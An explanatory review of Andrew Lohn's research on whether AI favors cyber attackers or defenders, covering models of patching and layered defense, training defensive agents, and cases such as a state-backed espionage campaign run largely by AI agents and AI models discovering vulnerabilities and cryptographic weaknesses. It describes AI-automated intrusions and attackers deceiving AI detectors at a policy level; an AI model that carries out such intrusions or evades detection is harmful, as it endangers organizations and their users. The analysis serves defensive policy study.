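Writing patches instantly removes only the short delay before the longer one of installing them. It lowers peak exposure by about 13 percent, whereas fivefold faster adoption lowers it by about 25 percent, and it doesn't help with the 78 percent of flaws that already had a patch on the first day. If AI makes writing both patches and exploits instant, about 30 percent more systems are exposed on day 100 than today. Attackers can use a new exploit at once, even if it sometimes fails, while administrators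 have to be sure that a new patch won't crash machines that a hospital or factory depends on. Lohn and Jackson therefore recommended research on installing patches, including better ways to test that they are safe.

The one-page summary, CSET's *Cyber Swords or Shields?*, states that fivefold faster adoption would reduce the number of exposed computers on day 100 "by 400 percent", which is impossible because a decrease can't exceed 100 percent. The full report repeats this wording without explaining it, but the figure can be derived from the equations. Exposure falls from about 37 percent of systems to about 10 percent, so today's level is roughly 400 percent of the improved one. The correct decrease is about 75 percent. The report also calls the benefit of instant patch writing, a drop of about 20 percent, "twenty times less", but it is about four times less when both benefits are measured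 as percentage decreases.

The ranking of the two remedies is fairly reliable because it depends only on patches taking much longer to install than to write. The exact percentages are less reliable. The model treats the timing of patches and exploits as unrelated, but the report notes that attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what a patch fixed, so an early patch can lead to an earlier exploit. The model also follows one flaw at a time. If AI finds many more flaws, as the second model suggests it might, administrators will have more patches to install and may fall further behind on each. In testimony four years later, Lohn still described getting patches into real systems as the hard part.

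### Layered defense against many attackers

Since some machines will always be unpatched, organizations don't rely on a single protection. *Layered defense*, also called defense in depth, puts several barriers in an attacker's way, such as passwords, firewalls, antivirus programs and limits on what each user may do. Lohn's *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) examines what happens to this approach when AI multiplies the number of attacks.

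Automated attacks are already very numerous, but they are mostly copies, so a defense that stops a worm once will usually stop it every time. Lohn supposed that AI could make every attempt different, giving each its own chance of success. If an attempt passes each layer with probability p, and there are n layers and N attempts, the chance of at least one breach is L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. When L is small, defenders can withstand about L/p^n attempts at that level of risk. Each extra layer multiplies that number by 1/p, so a steady increase in layers offsets an exponential increase in attacks.

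Layered defenses can work even when each layer is weak. With ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time, the chance that any of five attempts gets through is one in a thousand. Keeping it there against five million attempts would take about 16 more layers of the same quality, according to the formula. That is a small addition for a millionfold increase in attacks, but Lohn acknowledges that each layer may slow down the people who work behind it. The formula also assumes that layers fail independently, so it overstates the protection when one stolen administrator's password opens several of them.

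In a second version of the model, each layer only delays the attacker, and the defender tries to detect the intrusion before the attacker breaks the last one. If detection typically takes about as long as breaking one layer, about 20 layers are enough against a million attacks. If detection becomes half as fast relative to the attack, defenders need twice as many layers. Lohn thought it hard to say which side AI would speed up more, because much of the work on both sides already runs at machine speed. Defenders can still slow an attack deliberately, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

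### Attackers who learn

Both versions assume that an attacker gains nothing from earlier attempts. Lohn then considered an attacker who knows how to pass a layer every time after passing it once.

An invented example, which is not from his paper, shows how much this changes. Suppose a network has three layers and an attempt has a one-in-ten chance of passing each. Independent attempts must pass all three in one go, which takes about 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who keeps each layer already passed needs about ten tries per layer, or 30 in all. A fourth layer raises the first figure to 10,000 and the second only to 40. (Lohn's formula for the learner, n(1 − p)/p, counts failed tries only, so it gives 27 and 36.)

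Layers are of little use against an attacker who learns unless each try also risks detection. Lohn assumed that when defenders detect an attacker, they remove him and use their records to repair every layer he has broken, so he must start again. If there are n layers, and each try has probability p of breaking a layer and probability d of being noticed, one attacker's chance of breaking every layer is (1 − d)^(n(1−p)/p). In Lohn's example, 100,000 separate attackers face 15 layers, each layer takes about 20 tries to break, and defenders notice 5 percent of tries. The chance that any attacker succeeds is just under 5 percent. Doubling any one of the number of layers, the tries needed per layer or the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million.

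The same sensitivity works against the defender. If defenders notice only 1 percent of tries in that example instead of 5 percent, each attacker has about a 6 percent chance of success, and at least one in a group of a hundred would almost certainly get in. With no detection at all, the first patient attacker gets through after about 300 tries. Lohn notes that attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alarms. He also assumed that attackers don't share what they learn, but he left out a benefit to defenders, which is that a repair made after one attack may also shut out others.

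Lohn's public statements about layered defense seem to conflict. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), published the month after the paper, he called layered defenses promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. In December, after a Chinese espionage campaign had used Anthropic's models, he wrote an op-ed for *The National Interest* about the breakdown of defense in depth against adaptive, large-scale attackers, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), his testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, he said that the strategy "breaks down" against an AI that continually probes and learns where the holes are, citing the 2025 paper.

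The paper only partly reconciles the two positions. Layers work well against any number of independent attackers but badly against a learner whom nobody notices, so each statement is true of a different opponent. The paper also finds that when defenders do notice the learner, modest improvements can offset exponential growth in the number of attackers. The testimony omits that condition and so goes further than its source. The paper supports a general breakdown only if defenders miss nearly all of the probing or are slow to repair what it exposes.

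The second is quite plausible. Installing patches is one of the repairs the paper assumes defenders make after each detection, and in the 2022 model half of all systems go without a patch for 100 days. An AI attacker could return many times in that period. Still, the answer depends heavily on the detection rate, and Lohn gives no measured rate in the paper or the testimony.

### Training AI to defend networks

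Defenders would probably need AI to notice and repair damage as fast as an AI can cause it. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023), Lohn, Knack and colleagues had already drawn up a roadmap for software that would protect a network, respond to intruders and restore damaged systems without waiting for human instructions. CSET and Britain's Alan Turing Institute produced the work jointly, and CSET's American edition is titled *Autonomous Cyber Defense*.

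The roadmap concentrates on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, practices in a simulated network known as a gym. The agent receives data on the state of the network and chooses an action, such as cleaning an infected computer or setting up a decoy. The gym then calculates and returns the network's new state and a numerical reward. After many such steps, a training program adjusts the agent's neural network so that the agent more often picks actions that earn high rewards.

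These agents were tiny in 2023. The second CAGE Challenge, a contest run in an Australian training simulator called CybORG, had 13 simulated computers, scripted attackers and 158 possible defensive actions. The winning entry considered only 36 of those actions, and its neural networks had about 21,000 parameters, compared with 8.2 million for AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go. Real networks are much bigger. Even ten computers, each running ten programs with ten security settings, offer a thousand actions. When the researchers timed the winning code, generating practice steps took about 150 times as long as updating the neural network. More realistic simulators would therefore make training require considerably more computing time.

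Size was one of several obstacles. A reward for keeping malware off every machine might teach an agent to switch them all off. Agents also did poorly when the attacker's tactics or the simulated network changed slightly, and real networks change all the time. Companies and governments were reluctant to share the data that would make the gyms more realistic. Good defensive agents might need to practice against skilled attacking agents, which somebody could steal. An agent that waits for human approval loses its speed advantage, but one that acts alone can wipe the wrong computer. After interviewing 23 specialists, Lohn and his coauthors found no system in operational use and thought success was years away.

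Since then, researchers have begun to use general-purpose language models as defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to defend simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines against attacks by the same model. However, in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues still consider both the robustness of such agents and people's grounds for trusting them underdeveloped.

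## Whether AI favors attackers or defenders: the 2025 analysis and later cases

Each of Lohn's models covers one part of the contest between hackers and defenders, such as patching or layered defense. In 2025 he addressed the broader question of which side AI will help more.

Three years earlier he had seen little AI in real attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace*, his May 2022 testimony to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, Lohn (2022) said hackers hardly needed AI because ordinary scripts already did most of the work and a person only had to manage them. He expected attacks to become more autonomous, citing Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid. In 2015 the hackers took over the mouse and chose by hand what to switch off, but by the next year they had malware that could automate some of those choices. In *Securing the Future*, his June testimony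 to a House Homeland Security subcommittee, Lohn (2022) said AI might find security holes "in rare cases".

Once chatbots were widely used, it also mattered whether developers could stop them from giving harmful help. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, described four methods: editing the training data, training on examples of good answers, training on ratings by people or by an AI that follows written principles, and filtering prompts and responses. They considered controlling a model's outputs a hard technical problem.

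### How the 2025 analysis works

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments from the literature that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. He added 48 statements about the character of cyber conflict, such as that it is cheap to enter and hard to deter. These came from a forthcoming paper by Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and the late Robert Jervis, who is credited with founding the theory of the offense-defense balance. CSET published a shorter policy brief on the results the following month.

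Lohn considered how better AI would strengthen or weaken each argument, at four levels of ability. He didn't judge whether any of the arguments was correct. At the "status quo" level, AI speeds up skilled people but makes too many errors to work alone. "Reliable and independent" AI does routine work without supervision. "Expert" AI matches the best humans at rare and creative tasks, such as finding new vulnerabilities. At the "hard limits" level, AI surpasses every human and is constrained only by mathematics and physics. It still can't guess a random password faster than its computers allow, or copy data faster than the network can carry it. He left out a fifth level, at which AI would break even those limits, because it is hard to reason about an intelligence without limits.

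He also considered who would have the technology. A few organizations might keep the best systems to themselves or sell access without being able to police every customer. Alternatively, the systems might spread so widely that nobody could restrict them.

He then went through the arguments with a list of AI's possible strengths, such as speed and scale, and weaknesses, such as being easy to manipulate. After merging repeated ideas he had 44 expected effects in five groups. The brief reaches a different verdict on each group:

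| Group | Effects | Example | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital ecosystem | 11 | More code and services to protect | Mixed |
| Hardening of systems | 10 | Faster testing of patches | Defenders, if they keep pace with newly found vulnerabilities |
| Tactics during an attack | 8 | More attacks and more defenses | Defenders, if their own actions are reliable |
| Incentives and opportunities | 4 | Easier entry for unskilled attackers | Depends on how far defenses have hardened |
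| Strategy in conflict and crisis | 11 | Attacks ready in time for an invasion | Attackers |

### Two of the arguments in full

One argument that defenders have the advantage is that they shape the digital terrain. An army defending a castle chooses where to build the walls, and by a military rule of thumb the attacker needs three times as many soldiers. Defenders of a network have even more control, since they decide which connections exist, who may do what, and which software runs.

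Lohn first considered speed. An AI defender could rearrange a network during an attack, cutting off an intruder's foothold just as the intruder wants to use it. But people can prepare such changes in advance and trigger them just as fast. Some changes, such as wiping a computer, are also too risky to leave to a program that an attacker might trick.

Expertise matters more. Large companies configure their networks well because they employ large teams, which most other organizations can't afford. If expert-level AI were widely available, every organization could be as well protected as the best are now. Small ones might even become harder targets than large ones, because they have fewer systems to attack.

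Attackers would have expert AI too, and common wisdom holds that the best attackers can get into anything given enough time. Lohn replies that this is true only while many flaws remain undiscovered. Defenders using AI on a large scale might find and fix most of them, or design systems with fewer flaws, and then even a superhuman attacker would find few to exploit. The answer therefore depends on whether flaws run out, the same uncertainty that determined the outcome of his 2022 model of vulnerability discovery.

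The opposing argument is that attackers need only one success. An attacker can fail repeatedly with little consequence, unless the failures reveal his methods. If AI lets him try more often, defenders have to stop a larger share of attempts to keep the number of intrusions constant.

Lohn gives the example of a strong defensive AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses and a weak offensive AI that finds only a thousand. If the defender missed even one of those thousand, the attacker has a way in. Even if the defender had fixed 99.9 percent of all weaknesses (an invented figure) and the attacker's thousand were a random sample of them, the chance that at least one was still open would be about 63 percent.

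Two changes to the example weaken the argument. If the better AI finds every flaw the worse one finds, the attacker has nothing to exploit. An attack might also need several open flaws in a row, and with the same invented numbers, the chance that the attacker has at least three falls to 8 percent. So the argument is strong only where the two sides find different flaws and one flaw is enough for an attack. Lohn doesn't estimate how often that is the case.

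### Why he gives no single answer

In the brief, Lohn calls the question of whether AI will help offense or defense too broad. If AI made everything in cybersecurity much cheaper, defenders would save more because they spend more. Attackers could use their savings to attack more often. Those attacks might steal more data but disable fewer critical systems, or disable them for less time. Which side gained would depend on whether one measures money, stolen data or disruption.

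He is less neutral about the individual factors. He expects AI to harden digital systems as long as it doesn't find new vulnerabilities faster than defenders can deal with them. Defense involves a lot of dull work, such as cleaning up old code, checking alerts and applying security guidance, which runs to almost 500 pages in one US standard. AI could do this work without being especially creative. Defenders can also run large models on their own servers, whereas an attacker inside someone else's network must use a small model or risk discovery by sending data out. Defenders can also deliberately slow an attack, as in his model of layered defense.

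Attackers stand to gain most from AI at the strategic level. Cyberattacks have often taken too long to prepare for them to be useful in a fast-moving war, and their results have been too uncertain for leaders to rely on. AI could shorten the preparation and allow many attempts at once, so that at least one succeeds. More attempts also mean more accidents, including attacks that provoke a bigger response than anyone intended.

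A list like this can reveal effects that a narrower study would miss and the conditions each depends on. But Lohn doesn't weight the effects, so the list can't show whether AI favors attackers or defenders overall. Faster discovery of vulnerabilities is one of 44 entries and could outweigh all the others. Seven entries also include both directions, such as the prediction that AI will write code that is "more or less secure". Almost any future would be consistent with the whole list, so later events can test only the conditional claims, such as the one about keeping pace.

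In a 2026 CSET brief on AI risk, Lohn gives the example of predicting a die roll after seeing only three of the die's sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is then between one in six and four in six. The 44 effects don't support even a range like that, because nobody has estimated how large any of them is.

### What he recommends

The first of the brief's nine recommendations is to reward AI developers for reliability over originality. A faulty security update can do as much damage as an attack, while an attacker can usually tolerate mistakes and benefits more from new ideas. Lohn wanted research funding, benchmarks and news coverage to give more credit to systems that do simple tasks without errors. This recommendation fits poorly with his analysis of digital terrain, in which defenders do best by finding new flaws before attackers do, which takes originality.

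He also wanted more money for *provable security*, which means proving mathematically that a system cannot be broken in specified ways, given stated assumptions. Even a superhuman AI couldn't break such software directly. It would have to attack an assumption, such as that the hardware works properly, and defenders could concentrate on protecting that. Provable security is his main protection against the worst case, in which AI becomes very good at discovering vulnerabilities. So far, only a few small pieces of software and hardware have such proofs.

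Live patching, which repairs a program without restarting it, would help with slow patch installation, the main problem in his 2022 model. He advised operators of important systems to keep manual controls and the skill to use them. He wanted governments and companies to rehearse an emergency in which AI suddenly finds many flaws, including the decision to switch off critical systems until patches are ready. He also recommended standards for AI components, fewer network connections, built-in delays, and caution about giving one AI system too much secret information or control.

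### Other views of the balance

Several analysts have predicted which side will gain. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that future models may favor attackers. Withers thanks Lohn for his input in the acknowledgments. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* instead predicts openings for attackers in the short term and a lasting advantage for defenders.

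Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, also argues that AI favors defenders, because it is good at detection and poor at deception. Hacking depends on deception, since an intruder has to pass for a normal user. But Lohn points out that attackers can also deceive the AI used for detection, and that more capable models have historically offered more ways to do it. Maschmeyer's argument holds only if AI remains bad at deceiving both people and other AI systems.

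The political scientist Jenny Jun recommends studying particular targets rather than the overall balance. Lohn's paper partly does this by distinguishing six kinds of attackers and five kinds of defenders, from national governments to individuals, but its final list of effects mostly merges them again. The first large case after the paper suggests that these distinctions matter.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

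In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying operation in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its Claude models. CFR's *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* reports that the campaign targeted more than 30 organizations and that AI agents did up to 90 percent of the work. Healey, whose list Lohn had used, told Breaking Defense (2025) that earlier uses of AI had helped with only one or a few stages of an attack, while this one seemed to have automated nearly all of them. He could imagine such an attack working well against smaller defense contractors, but not the largest. The other experts interviewed agreed that the hardest targets were still out of reach.

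Seven months earlier Lohn had described AI as often too unreliable to work on its own, a view that was soon out of date. Other parts of his analysis fit the case well. He had expected AI to make attacks that were already fast and numerous more independent, and by his account the hackers used familiar tools but could try many approaches. The paper also noted that a company selling access to its models can watch for misuse, as Anthropic did. Hackers running a freely available model on their own computers would not be monitored this way, and the public might never hear of their campaigns. The known cases therefore can't show how common such attacks are.

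Less skilled attackers have benefited too. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker reportedly got into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. Lohn had predicted both the lower barrier to entry and the remedy, routine hardening, which would have stopped these break-ins. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that security experts similarly think established measures can largely control the risk.

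### Mythos and the 2026 testimony

Routine measures help less against previously unknown flaws. By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. Citing national security, the company gave selected organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, access for defensive work under a program called Project Glasswing (United States Cybersecurity Magazine, 2026). CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* adds that the model can combine several weaknesses to take over a whole system. This makes it somewhat less reassuring that an attack may need more than one flaw.

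Glasswing is an example of the restricted access that Lohn considered in 2025, and it gives defenders a head start. Whether they can use that head start depends on how fast they can fix bugs. In March, Otto (2026) had reported in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* that three prominent security specialists warned that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them.

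At the end of April, Lohn told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that it was "not clear yet who benefits". He said attackers were mostly experimenting, and the danger of a much stronger Chinese hacking force was still more hypothetical than real. Meanwhile, the defenders who maintain software had more bug reports than they could handle, and some had closed the programs that pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic had not released its full list of vulnerabilities because it too was overwhelmed. This is close to the condition under which defenders would lose their advantage, according to the 2025 brief.

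Lohn proposed changing how researchers disclose vulnerabilities. They usually give a software maker 90 days' notice before publishing a flaw. He suggested that the period should also depend on how many flaws researchers report at once, and that whoever finds a flaw may need to write the patch and do more of the testing. A longer period gives other people more time to find the same flaw while users remain unprotected, and Lohn estimated that Chinese models were only about half a year behind American ones.

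The rest of his advice concerned theft. AI companies hold the models and a backlog of unpatched flaws, which makes them attractive targets, and a stolen model would end the head start that restricted access provides. Lohn called for specific, mandatory security rules for large AI developers, which could be defined using California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. If Congress would not pass a law, he thought the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might be able to issue directives, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways. He also wanted Congress to demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before giving them energy, financing or relief from regulation.

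In May Lohn issued a new version of his paper on layered defense, with its main finding unchanged.

### The PHP flaws and the weaknesses in cryptography

In October 2026, defenders faced something like the emergency Lohn had wanted them to rehearse. PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

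Defenders found these flaws first, and restricting access gave some of them time to install the patch. That supports Lohn's view that defenders can use their control of the terrain to make up for slow patching. But it is weak evidence about the longer run, because five days is short compared with the months many systems go unpatched. Longer disclosure periods would also leave more time for leaks like this one.

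Cryptography may be harder to repair. Lohn wrote in 2025 that most encryption in use is not provably secure and that experts only believe it is difficult to break. He said a sufficiently intelligent AI could break it unless the world switched to provably secure methods. He placed this possibility at the "hard limits" level, beyond the best human experts.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and told the US government first. They see no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The weaknesses may not allow practical attacks, and the Financial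 Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit. Even so, only 20 months after Lohn's remark, AI had found flaws that no human specialist was publicly known to have found.

The two companies are moving sooner to newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and they say the weaknesses do not affect those standards. The security of the new standards also rests on problems that mathematicians believe, but have not proved, to be hard, so this is not the switch Lohn described. The one-time pad, the best-known encryption with an unconditional proof of security, needs a secret key as long as the message, which makes it impractical for most of the internet. New encryption also cannot protect messages that attackers have already copied under the old encryption and stored until they can read them.
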